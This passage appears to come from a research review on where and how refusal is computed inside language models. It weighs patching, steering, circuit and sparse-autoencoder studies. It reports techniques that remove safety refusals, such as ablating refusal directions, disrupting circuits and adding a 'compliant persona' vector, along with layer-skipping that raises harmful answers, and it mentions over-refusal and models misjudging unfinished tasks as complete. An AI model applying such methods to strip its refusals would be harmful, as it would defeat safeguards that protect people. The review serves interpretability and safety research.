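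The models also differ in where removing the refusal direction has the greatest effect. Reblitz-Richardson searched for the best single layer and found it at a relative depth of 0.41 in Llama, 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.59 in OLMo-3. Llama's layer is again earlier than OLMo-3's. All three are in the middle third, though Llama's is close to the lower edge.

### Restoring a refusal with a few patches

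Models sometimes refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly but answer it in another form. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) looked for the smallest change inside the model that would restore the refusal.

Their patches are much smaller than those in the experiments above. Each one copies a single sparse-autoencoder feature, at one token, from the run that the model refused. The procedure works as follows:

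1. Estimate, for every feature at every token, how much copying it would move the predicted first word towards that of the refusal.
2. Copy the feature with the best estimate.
3. Recalculate the estimates with that patch in place, then repeat, up to 20 times.

The third step matters because a patch that looked useful may add nothing once another patch has restored part of the signal. A version that ranked all the patches only once, at the start, did worse.

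In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the refusal took six to eight patches on average, and by layer 7 (relative depth 0.22) the method succeeded in every case. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, it succeeded only from about layer 36 (0.58), with nine patches on average. Later layers needed fewer patches.

The results don't necessarily mean that refusal depends on early layers in Llama and on layers past the midpoint in Gemma, because an early patch on the request's words comes close to changing the request, and all the later layers can still process the change. In Llama, a few features are enough to restore the refusal, but this doesn't show that the model has determined its reply by layer 7.

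Gemma's early failures are more interesting, because the later layers would have acted on an early patch there too. Perhaps the relevant information is spread over many tokens and features until past the midpoint, so 20 small changes can't restore it. Alternatively, Gemma's autoencoders may have had no suitable feature to copy. They were trained on the base model's activations on web pages, code and scientific articles, whereas Llama's were trained partly on chat and misaligned text.

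Gemma-3-27B and the Qwen model that Xu and colleagues used are the largest models in these patching studies, with 27 billion parameters each. In both, patches began to work well only at a relative depth of about 0.58. This may be a coincidence, since the methods have so little in common, but it is a reason not to assume that results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters apply to larger ones. Hu and colleagues also say they lack the evidence to extend their choice of layers to models with 70 billion parameters or more.

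Kumar and Ahuja also recorded which tokens the method selected. At layer 3 of Llama (0.09), it selected mostly tokens in the request. At layer 7, it did not strongly favor any group of tokens. At layer 15 (0.47), it selected mainly template tokens, along with some of the request's punctuation. These results support the diagonal that Hu and colleagues found with different prompts and a different kind of patch. They also suggest that the refusal onset in Hu and colleagues' results may depend partly on punctuation. In the bomb request, the token just after the harmful word is a question mark, and a word in that position might have less effect.

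Restoring a refusal is weaker evidence than producing a new one in a harmless request. The underlying request here is harmful, so disturbing whatever suppressed the refusal, in any way, could restore it. Kwon's experiments with harmless donors showed this problem with much larger patches. Arbitrary small changes are evidently not enough, since two older ways of choosing features routinely failed even after 20 patches. Disruption is a less likely explanation of Hu and colleagues' results because their cake request has no suppressed refusal to restore.

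Kumar and Ahuja also counted a refusal as restored once the first word matched, but they found that in some cases this match poorly predicted the full reply.

### Intent, or the word "bomb"

The prompts in *Refusal mechanisms* and in the work of Hu and colleagues differ in an openly dangerous word, such as "bomb". The patched vector could therefore carry the user's intent, a judgement that the request is harmful, or only the word itself.

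The replies from 2023 are some evidence against the last possibility. When the experimenters copied and amplified the outputs of six attention heads at the bracket, the model's replies named a different danger for each harmless object. It declined to help make a teddy bear "or any other living being". It said a fishing rod could be used to fish without a licence and a quilt could be for a drug lord. If the patch had carried the word "bomb", one might expect some of these replies to mention explosives, but none did.

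But the words "teddy bear" and "quilt" were still in the prompt at their own positions, and the model could attend to them while it wrote, so it might well have kept to the topic even if the bracket had carried "bomb". The invented reasons may also come from writing the reply rather than from the patch, since the model usually goes on to mention harm once it has written that it can't help.

A better check would use a harmless donor request that ends in the same word, such as "How do I make a bath bomb?" An experimenter could copy the question mark's state from that request into the cake request, then do the same with the real bomb request. If both made the model refuse to explain cakes, the state would carry little more than the word. If only the real bomb request did, the model would have combined the word with its context by that layer. The first layer at which the two donors have different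 effects would be more informative than the height of any peak.

Hu and colleagues line prompts up on a harmful word, so their method also has no natural place to align a request without one, such as a request for a neighbour's work schedule. Their 40 pairs therefore leave out the requests for which a representation of intent would matter most.

The restoration experiments give limited evidence that refusal can depend on features broader than a single word. In one example from Kumar and Ahuja, two patches at layer 11 of Llama (0.34) restored a refusal of a request about illegal firearms. At a template token, one patch raised a feature that is normally active on many kinds of harmful requests, including violent, sexual and illegal ones, so it is clearly not just a detector for a word like "bomb". The other patch lowered a feature associated with harmless requests for code. However, this is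 only one example, and the meaning assigned to each feature is an interpretation. When they repeated the experiment at layer 3, the last patch strengthened a feature for harmless questions, which has no obvious reason to cause refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson's pairs, such as the two requests about an employer's money, don't depend on one dangerous noun. Removing the harmful version still weakened Llama's refusal readout up to layer 14, so a trigger word alone is unlikely to explain that readout by the lower part of the middle third of the layers. The result doesn't isolate intent, because the requests in each pair also differ in their consequences.

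None of these pairs changes what the model is allowed to do. An experimenter could test the effect of permission by patching activations between two runs of the same request, one with instructions that permit an answer and one with instructions that forbid it. If copying an activation from the second run into the first caused a refusal, that activation would have to reflect the instructions.

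## Attention heads that link a harm signal to refusal

Whatever triggers a refusal has to get from the request to the end of the prompt, and only attention heads can carry it there. The most detailed account of which heads do this is *How Alignment Routes*, which Frank first released in April 2026 and had revised considerably by October. It proposes the following circuit in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers:

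1. By layers 15 and 16, the model has a detection signal that separates politically sensitive questions from comparable ordinary ones.
2. One attention head in layer 17, the gate, picks up this signal and writes a vector that affects later heads.
3. Several heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal.
4. Components in layers 30 to 35 turn the result into words.

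Detection and the gate are at relative depths of 0.42 to 0.47 and the amplifiers at 0.61 to 0.64, so the circuit would fit the middle-layer account well. The logit lens results are consistent with the circuit's last step. Refusal words first appeared at layer 24, for 7% of the prompts, and became more common only at layers 34 and 35.

The main case, however, is political censorship, and a question about Tiananmen Square is not a request for help with anything harmful. Frank tested ordinary safety refusals in Phi-4-mini on 120 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and found the gate in layer 13 of 32.

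In Qwen, the effect of the detection signal also depends on the topic. When Frank amplified it, the model refused 75% of the Xinjiang prompts but none of the Hong Kong prompts, to which it gave slanted answers instead. These figures are rough because each category had only eight prompts.

### Why the first search misses the gate

Frank looked for the circuit in three steps, starting with direct logit attribution. This method measures how far a component's output moves the final word scores by itself. Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's share can be calculated separately (after allowing for the model's final rescaling):

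direct contribution = (u_answer − u_refusal) · head output

Here u_answer is the readout vector for the first word of the model's answer to the ordinary question, and u_refusal is the average readout vector for words such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot". A negative contribution favours refusal.

Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a head has through later components. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early head writes a vector at right angles to the answer-minus-refusal direction, so its direct contribution is 0. If a later head responds to that vector by moving the score 3 points towards refusal, the method counts all 3 points as the later head's contribution, even though they depended on the earlier head. This is why the method misses the gate in Qwen3-8B. The gate accounts for less than 1% of the direct contributions, and it ranked between 277th and 314th of 1,152 heads under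 four versions of the measure.

The second step was a form of head ablation. For each head, Frank suppressed the part of its activity that writes along the detection direction and measured how much more likely the ordinary answer became. In Qwen3-8B, suppressing an amplifier in layer 22 had the largest effect.

Only the third step, an interchange test, singled out the gate. Frank took the ten highest-ranked heads from the ablation step and swapped each one's activations between the sensitive prompt s and its ordinary counterpart c. The outcome was the loss L on the ordinary answer, which is low when the model finds that answer likely:

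necessity = (L(s) − L(s with the head from c)) / (L(s) − L(c))

sufficiency = (L(c with the head from s) − L(c)) / (L(s) − L(c))

Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency effects as a possible trigger, and a head with a necessity effect but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier. Frank ran this test on only ten of the model's 1,152 heads, so the gate is the best trigger among those ten but may not be the best in the model.

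### A firm effect of about 1%

The gate's necessity is 1.1% and its sufficiency is 0.3%. If the ordinary answer had a loss of 4 after the sensitive question and 1 after its own, swapping the gate would lower the 4 to 3.967 or raise the 1 to 1.009. (These losses are invented, but the percentages are Frank's.)

Such a small effect can still be statistically significant, with p below 0.001, because a p-value depends on consistency as well as size. Frank randomly reversed the signs of the effects for each of the 120 prompt pairs, recalculated a score that combines necessity and sufficiency, and repeated this 10,000 times. Even the highest score among the ten heads never reached the observed value. As a rough illustration, if the effect averages 1.1% and has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across pairs, its standard error is 3/√120 ≈ 0.27 points, so the average is about four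 standard errors from zero.

The measure may understate the gate's part in refusals. Even a model willing to discuss both subjects would be unlikely to answer a question about Tiananmen Square with an answer about the Berlin Wall, so the difference in subject probably accounts for some of the gap between L(s) and L(c). Qwen also refused few of the 120 sensitive prompts, so most of the prompts behind the 1.1% produced some other kind of answer. An automated check counted nine refusals, and two human raters working separately counted 22 and 44.

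But other components also seem to contribute substantially. MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct contributions on the full set of prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic. When Frank repeated the interchange test with the detection direction as the outcome, the leading MLP layers had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate.

Frank also set the gate's output to zero and recalculated the later heads' direct contributions. In Qwen, the amplifiers' contributions fell by 5% to 26%. In a smaller comparison on 20 pairs, zeroing the gate reduced contributions by 10.5% on average, compared with an average of 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths and a maximum of 7.7% among them. This is reasonable evidence that the later heads depend partly on the gate. However, some heads contributed more without the gate, including one in layer 22 of Qwen and one in layer 16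 of Phi-4-mini that Frank had identified as that model's top amplifier.

### What happens to the replies

None of these measurements counts refusals, so Frank also had people judge replies from Phi-4-mini, with 33 in each condition:

| Heads that Frank intervened on | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

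Disabling this gate left almost all the refusals in place, so it isn't a gate in the ordinary sense, and Frank calls it only a trigger. The ten-head result is much better evidence that attention heads matter for refusal, but it doesn't support the idea that a single point controls it.

In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the identified heads together only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. Later heads in that model do contribute less when Frank removes the gate, so a circuit can look convincing in internal measurements but hardly affect the reply.

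The evidence that Phi-4-mini's gate can be sufficient for refusal is stronger. The gate barely activates for requests in an unfamiliar form, although the detection signal partly returns in deeper layers. When Frank copied in the gate's activation from the plainly worded version, an automated check counted 58 refusals out of 120, up from none. The gate could thus restore about half of the refusals even though it was unnecessary for nearly all of them, as one would expect if it were one of several possible triggers. The same experiment restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B.

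### Candidates in twelve models

The April version reported a gate in nine models. The October version covers twelve, but Frank examined nine of these less closely and describes the heads in them only as candidates.

In the table below, the interchange column gives the layer of the head with the highest combined necessity and sufficiency. The ablation column gives the layer of the head with the largest effect in the second step. Frank numbers layers from zero, so layer 31 is the last in a 32-layer model.

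| Model | Layers | Interchange | Relative depth | Ablation | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 13 | 0.50 | 13 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 13 | 0.41 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 17 | 0.47 | 22 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 27 | 0.96 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 25 | 0.89 | 18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | 31 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 38 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.57 |
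| GLM-Z1-9B | 40 | 19 | 0.48 | 19 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 24 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 56 | 0.88 | 56 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 26 | 0.33 | 23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 79 | 0.99 | 77 | 0.96 |

Two of these depths differ from Frank's. Frank places Phi-4-mini's gate 33% of the way through the model, but the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives the model 32 layers, which puts layer 13 at 41%. Frank's figure of 79% for Phi-4 would require 48 layers, but the model has 40.

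Frank studied only the first three models in the table with every method, and their gates are all in the middle third of the layers. Among the other nine, only GLM-Z1-9B has its interchange head there. Llama-3.3-70B's is just below that range, and the remaining seven are at a depth of 0.88 or more. This is poor evidence for a general rule that a gate in the middle layers starts the refusal.

The late heads may not be gates. Those in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-72B are in the final layer, so there are no later attention heads for them to trigger. A head that writes almost directly to the output can do well in an interchange test without triggering other heads. The search in these nine models also began with direct logit attribution, the step that ranked Qwen's gate so low, and may have missed similar heads in their middle layers. By the ablation measure, seven of the twelve heads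 are in the middle third. The table therefore leaves open whether the other models have mid-depth gates.

The choice of prompts matters too. Frank's leading candidate in Llama moved from layer 13, in the middle of the model, to layer 27, at the end, when the number of prompt pairs rose from 16 to 120. *Refusal mechanisms* chose its six heads with a set about as small as Frank's smaller one, which is a reason to be careful with that result too. In Llama-3.3-70B, the location depended on how Frank picked candidates. One screen selected a head in layer 77 with a necessity of 1.3%, and another selected the one in layer 26, which has a necessity of 2.0% but slightly negative sufficiency.

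Four pairs of models from the same generation allow a comparison by size. The interchange head is relatively deeper in the larger model each time:

- Gemma-2, from 2 to 9 billion parameters: 0.50 to 0.90.
- Phi-4, from 3.8 to 14 billion: 0.41 to 0.95.
- Qwen3, from 8 to 32 billion: 0.47 to 0.88.
- Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion: 0.89 to 0.99.

The largest effect of ablating any one head also shrinks in each pair, falling from 1.422 to 0.083 nats per token in Phi-4. Frank first suggested that larger models need more layers to form the detection signal, but the October version leaves the cause open. All four pairs would show a trend towards greater depth one time in 16 by chance. The two Llama models show the opposite trend, though Frank doesn't count them as a pair because they belong to different generations.

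*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when a model processes a harmful request, and found that the most influential were concentrated in the lower layers. It selected heads by where they attend, whereas Frank selected them by what they write, so there is little reason to expect the two searches to find the same heads.

### Circuits around the refusal direction

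If no single head has much effect, a larger group might. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for sets of edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. They split the model at layer 15 (relative depth 0.54), where they had found a strong refusal direction.

The 3,000 highest-scoring edges before that layer, out of 260,956, were enough to control refusal in most cases. Disrupting them reduced the model's refusal rate on 64 harmful prompts from 93.8% to 20.3%. The log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while disrupting random sets of edges left them above 4.5.

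They then left the edges disrupted but restored the activation's component along the refusal direction at layer 15, which is a single number at each prompt token. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. This suggests that almost everything these early connections contribute to refusal passes through a single direction near the middle of the model.

The test is partly circular, though. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found the edges by removing the refusal direction and looking for connections that would rebuild it, so it isn't surprising that restoring the direction repaired most of the damage. This method was less likely to find early edges that promote refusal by another route. They therefore limit the result to this set of edges and don't conclude that all refusal is one-dimensional.

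*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examines how later attention heads use the refusal direction. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information from those tokens. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B by adding or subtracting refusal directions while holding all the attention weights at their normal values. This reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%, so steering works mostly by changing what the heads copy rather than how they weight the tokens.

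In Qwen3-8B, they added the direction at layer 20, between Frank's gate and amplifiers. Amplifiers that copy and strengthen an existing signal would fit both sets of results. But steering adds the direction at every token, so heads can pick it up without attending to a particular part of the request. In an ordinary refusal, a head may first have to attend to the harmful part. Reproducing 85% of the steering effect required about 8% to 11% of the edges from the steered layer onwards, or about 16,000 edges in Qwen3-8B.

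### Features upstream of refusal

Circuits made of heads and edges show where a signal travels, but not what it represents. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* investigated what it represents by working backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, it calculated which small changes to the activations at layer 5 (relative depth 0.19) would most increase the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15 (0.58). It then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that matched those changes.

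One prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which the model normally provided. The feature with the most influence on refusal responds to sexual content, and others in the top five concern sexual violence and domination. Features for social gestures, farewells and greetings worked against refusal. When the experimenters added the sexual-content feature to the prompt's tokens, the model refused, saying that sexually explicit content went against its guidelines. Similarly, an infectious-disease feature made the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment, and a scam feature made it refuse a question about getting paid by a client.

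So the refusal direction can respond to how the model interprets an action, even when the words stay the same. This is closer to intent than a harm score is. However, the model did not originally refuse any of these prompts, so the experiment identifies features that could cause a refusal but may not normally do so. The three prompts were also written to be borderline, and the choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

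In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested requests that models refuse. They found features that influenced refusal in seven categories of harm, then labelled those common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

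This supports a path from harm to refusal, but the size of the effect needs careful interpretation. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm features by −3, a much stronger intervention than switching them off, yet about half of the refusal activity remained. They also drew both groups from features already close to the refusal direction, so some "harm" features may be refusal features that apply to only some categories.

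Anthropic's researchers described a fuller sequence in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for particular dangers feed into general "harmful request" features, which promote a refusal. The general features are active mainly in conversations with a user, and the researchers suggest that fine-tuning built them from concepts of harm learned in pretraining. In one example, a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model will write one for either product alone but refuses to write one for the mixture, which produces a toxic gas, so it has to combine two harmless words to recognise the danger.

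The model also seems to combine the object with the action. In a request to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" activate features for making a bomb, which then activate the harmful-request features. In a related prompt that the model had begun to answer, activating a "make a bomb" feature could cause an immediate refusal, whereas activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. This is some of the best evidence that refusal can depend on what the user wants done, although it doesn't separate intent from harm. The method also doesn't explain how attention heads select the tokens they copy from, which is where Frank's gate would be.

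## Evidence that later layers settle the outcome

If a model's middle layers represent a request as harmful and the model answers it anyway, then what those layers represented did not determine the reply. This is the best argument against the view that the middle layers decide refusals, but a large patching effect near the output isn't enough to support it. Supporting it requires experiments that leave the middle layers' computation intact and change only what happens afterwards.

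### Recognised as harmful, and answered

*SafeDepth* comes close to such an experiment, although it is mainly about reducing computation safely. Some variants of chat models skip layers for tokens that seem to need less processing. One of them, FlexiDepth, is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It always runs the first 16 layers but can skip any of layers 17 to 32. On a set of harmful requests, many of them disguised, ordinary Llama gave harmful answers 8% of the time, compared with 42% for FlexiDepth.

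Most of the damage came from skipping layers while the model read the request. When the experimenters made FlexiDepth run every layer during that stage, harmful answers fell to 10%, compared with 36% when it ran every layer only while writing the reply. They also tried restoring just one layer during reading. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50% to 22%, but restoring layer 23 cut them only to 47%, and restoring layer 32 had no effect. The sample for this test was probably small, since the percentages are all multiples of 1/32.

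As the layer-16 probe's AUC of 0.946 indicates, the information about harm was there. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 had a positive harm score at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. The experimenters then switched one later layer on or off while the model read the prompt, and counted a reversal only if two automated judges agreed on it:

- Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers. Another 170 refusals stayed as they were.
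- Running a layer that the model would have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

In one example, the layer-16 probe scored a request for a fake news report about a government disaster as strongly harmful. The model refused the request when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer.

Skipping a single layer past the midpoint can reverse a reply, but it did so for only about 3% of the refusals. The other 97% may have survived because earlier layers had already settled them or because the remaining layers made up for the missing one, and the counts fit both explanations. The counts may also not describe an ordinary model very well. The reference runs already skipped some layers, so the tests appear to have used FlexiDepth, and the 62 harmful answers may be due in large part to those skipped layers.

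Another problem with the 62 requests is that the later layers may have had nothing to overturn. The probe detects harm, which models represent separately from refusal, so the middle layers may have registered the harm without producing any refusal signal. A probe trained to predict the model's actual reply would help show whether they did. Xu and colleagues measured something similar in their 64-layer Qwen model, using a direction fitted to the model's own refusals at each layer. It first predicted refusals with an AUC above 0.95 at layer 31, a relative depth of 0.48. In that model, at least, information about the outcome, and not just about harm, was available by the midpoint.

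The layers that mattered most in *SafeDepth* (18, 20 and 21) are also in the middle third of the model, at relative depths of 0.56 to 0.66. Layer 23, at 0.72, hardly mattered. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that refusal is settled as soon as harm becomes readable at layer 16. If anything, they support the idea that the upper middle layers settle it.

A separate test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The experimenters took a harmless request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last-token vector at layer 16 with one from a request to exploit such flaws. The model began by saying it was "not capable of providing tutorials", then offered an outline of how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not produce that statement. This is only one example, but it suggests that the state at layer 16 already pushed the model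 towards refusing, though not strongly enough to stop it from helping.

### Why late effects are easy to find

Removing a late layer may change the reply even if that layer only carries out a decision that earlier layers made. Removing late layers may also change replies in tasks unrelated to refusal. Patching late layers at the last token is equally ambiguous evidence.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) copied the vector at the answer position from a question about a text's sentiment into a multiple-choice knowledge question. The model still chose one of the multiple-choice options when the copying was done in the early layers, but beyond a certain depth it answered with a sentiment label. The late vector carried the answer to the sentiment question, and copying it couldn't show which layers had worked that answer out. *For What Reason?* (2026) found a similar switch at about layer 15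 of a Llama model, in a task about whether two clauses are related by cause or by contrast, and concluded that the later layers mostly pass the decision on.

Several results that seem to place refusal in the late layers don't survive this objection. The clearest case is a mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a given component. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, ran small Qwen and Llama models on harmful prompts and replaced one layer's activations with those from a similar harmless prompt. They measured

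effect = distance(harmful, harmless) − distance(patched, harmless)

The distance here is the total difference in probability across all possible next tokens, from 0 to 2. A positive effect means the patch moved the model's prediction towards its prediction for the harmless prompt. The effect was near zero in the middle layers, rose in the late ones and turned negative in the last. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful answers arise in the late layers, mainly in the MLPs.

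Base models, which have had no training to refuse, showed the same broad pattern, so the late rise can't be specific to refusal. The measure also doesn't count refusals or harmful answers. In a worked example with a bomb and a book, the most likely next token in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was "calor" before patching and "shelter" after the most effective patch, and neither word begins a refusal or a tutorial.

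The shape of the curve is also hard to explain. The paper describes the patch as replacing the hidden states of every token in a layer. If the prompts line up token by token, such a patch would have the same full effect at every layer, and never a negative one. The reported curve must therefore have another cause, such as misaligned tokens or a patch that replaced only part of the state. Until the cause is clear, the study is not usable evidence about where refusal happens.

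Maskey and colleagues looked for individual attention heads that cause over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded one head's output at the last token of a prompt the model answered, substituted it while the model processed a prompt it had refused, and checked whether the model still refused. Substituting the output of any one of the three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30, stopped 3 of 49 over-refusals. Two other heads, in layers 25 and 27, stopped 2 each. None of the 15 heads they list stopped any of ten refusals of harmful requests.

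All the successful patches were in late layers, as one would expect from patches at the last token. This method could not have detected a middle-layer head that acts on an earlier token, such as the punctuation after a harmful word. The numbers are also too small to support a strong conclusion. Three changes in 49 is a weak result for the best of many heads, since any disturbance might change the outcome on a few borderline prompts, and zero in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. Maskey and colleagues say they have not identified a circuit, and they suggest that refusal is spread over many layers. Steering the whole residual stream at layer 30 had a larger effect, reducing over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. But that close to the output, steering may change the wording of a reply without affecting whatever led to it.

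The correlation that García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) report in *Refusal Steering* is weaker evidence still. They studied political refusals in Qwen3-Next-80B, found that activations at layer 42 correlated most strongly with refusal (0.835), and concluded that refusal operates mainly in the upper layers. However, they took the activations at the last token before the reply, where late layers would correlate with the reply in any case.

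### Late patches in a 64-layer model

Xu and colleagues report patching results, but they tested different things in their main experiment and their appendix. They compared objectionable claims phrased as statements with the same claims phrased as questions. In 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements and 8.3% of the questions.

To choose a layer for further work, they took seven other pairs in which the model refused only the statement, and copied activations from the question's run into the statement's run:

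| Tokens copied | Refusals removed, layers 51 to 55 |
|---|---|
| The punctuation mark | 0 of 7 |
| The last token | 4 of 7 (5 of 7 at layer 55) |
| All 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end | 7 of 7 |

The experiment included no earlier layers for comparison, so it doesn't prove that refusal depends on layers at relative depths of 0.80 to 0.86. The perfect score is also less informative than it seems, because the statement and the question in the paper's leading example differ only in their final punctuation. Copying everything from that mark onwards transfers the first word of the model's reply to the question at any layer.

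The appendix covers all 64 layers, and the late curve for the last two tokens comes from there. At the last layer, the patch closed the whole gap in first-word scores, a result Xu and colleagues call trivial.

The patch at layer 33 closed only 13% of the gap, even though refusal was predictable from layer 31. This is probably because the later layers kept bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, which the patch did not change. If so, the curve shows when the last two tokens stop depending on the rest of the prompt, and the outcome could have been fixed well before that.

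One finding from the late layers holds up. Xu and colleagues wrote a third version of each claim, which withheld the speaker's endorsement and then restored it. In 13 cases, the model refused the statement but not the third version, although its replies to that version showed that it had correctly interpreted the endorsement. They took the difference between the two versions at layer 52 (0.81) and kept only the part that lay along the change from statement to question. Adding this part restored refusal in 11 of the 13 cases. When they first removed the part's component along the refusal direction at the last two tokens, adding it restored refusal in only one case.

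So the refusal direction still has a causal role at layer 52, and the model's understanding of a message is not enough to determine its reply. Both could be true even if the late layers did not produce the difference, since it could already have been present 20 layers earlier.

### Overriding a refusal at layer 20

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* reports a much larger reversal. It computed a "compliant persona" direction by contrasting instructions to share information fully with instructions to withhold it. The experimenters added this direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B (0.63) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.71) and tested both models on 313 harmful prompts. These are some of the refusal rates:

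| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |

The paper concludes that the model first computes refusal and its persona then gates it in the late layers. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left Llama's refusal rate at 1.6%, so the recovery in refusals was specific to removing the persona direction.

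But the experimenters had put that direction there. Removing it at layer 20 undid their change, and removing it at layer 18 did nothing because they hadn't added it yet. If they had added it at layer 10, removing it would probably have worked from an earlier layer too. The gate's apparent location therefore follows from the study's design, which could not have found an earlier one.

The initial drop is still evidence despite this criticism. The first 19 layers had processed each harmful request normally, and Llama would almost always have gone on to refuse, but a change at layer 20 prevented this. The model still gave coherent replies to all 50 harmless test prompts, so the added vector didn't just break it. On the harmful prompts, though, 56% of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and the paper describes such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. A control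 that *added* a random vector of the same size would have helped.

The persona direction is also not very distinct from refusal. The instructions on the withholding side included an instruction to refuse. At layer 20 of Llama, the persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction, so adding a large amount of it also subtracts some of the refusal direction.

The experimenters also tried to bring refusals back by adding the refusal direction. In Llama this worked partly at layer 22, where the rate rose to 42.8%, but not at layer 14, where it was 2.6%. They take the failure at layer 14 as evidence that the persona acts downstream of the refusal computation. (They call layer 14 early, but it is at a relative depth of 0.44 in Llama and 0.50 in Qwen.)

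Automated judges disagreed about the replies in that condition. One labelled 98% of them unsafe, a second gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.008 out of 1, and a third gave them 0.01 out of 3 for leaking harmful information, which is less than the unmodified model scored. The replies were probably not ordinary harmful answers. The paper acknowledges that adding the refusal direction early may cause a separate kind of failure, so this comparison adds little evidence.

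The drop can be compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's finding in the same Llama model that removing harmful content at layer 16 no longer consistently weakened the refusal signal. By layer 16, refusal may no longer depend on how harmful the request is but still be open to other influences, such as a disposition to answer freely. That disposition would be closer to what the model is allowed to do than to what the user wants, and the model would combine the two somewhere after the midpoint. This is speculative, because the experimenters chose layer 20 and supplied the disposition themselves.

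Late influences of this kind can occur without steering, at least in other tasks. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that decide whether an agent has finished a task when a written record may wrongly list it as complete. A probe on a middle layer identified the true state with an accuracy of 0.89 on a test set of unfinished tasks recorded as complete, but the model's own decisions were right only 48% of the time. Patching showed that only 21% to 25% of the record's influence was present at layer 24 in the two domains reported, so most of it arrived later. The objection that late layers merely carry out earlier decisions therefore doesn't always hold, though nobody has shown a comparable late input in an ordinary refusal.

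### A study that both sides can cite

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* contains some of the best evidence for each side. It studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and the major Indian languages. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Most layers divide their MLP into many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token.

The middle layers represent harm in much the same way in all six languages tested. A probe could identify a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, but only 40% at layer 11 (0.58). At that layer, the harm directions for the five Indian languages had cosines of about 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* then took harmful requests in the Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the harm direction at one layer, repeating this at every generated token:

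| Layer | Relative depth | Answers turned into refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.42 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 80% |
| 12 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 14 | 0.74 | 29% |

The study's main test at layer 10 gave 65%, with an interval of 50% to 78%, so small differences in this table mean little. A random direction of the same size produced about 13% refusals. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

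The sharp fall after layer 10 can be read as evidence for the middle layers, and the paper suggests that the model commits to refusing or answering at around layers 11 and 12. The fall could also have other causes. The sweep used the same steering coefficient throughout, so if the model's vectors grow with depth, as they usually do, the same addition has less effect in later layers. A harm signal added late also leaves fewer layers to turn it into a refusal, but this explanation still implies that the conversion from harm to refusal begins in or near the middle third.

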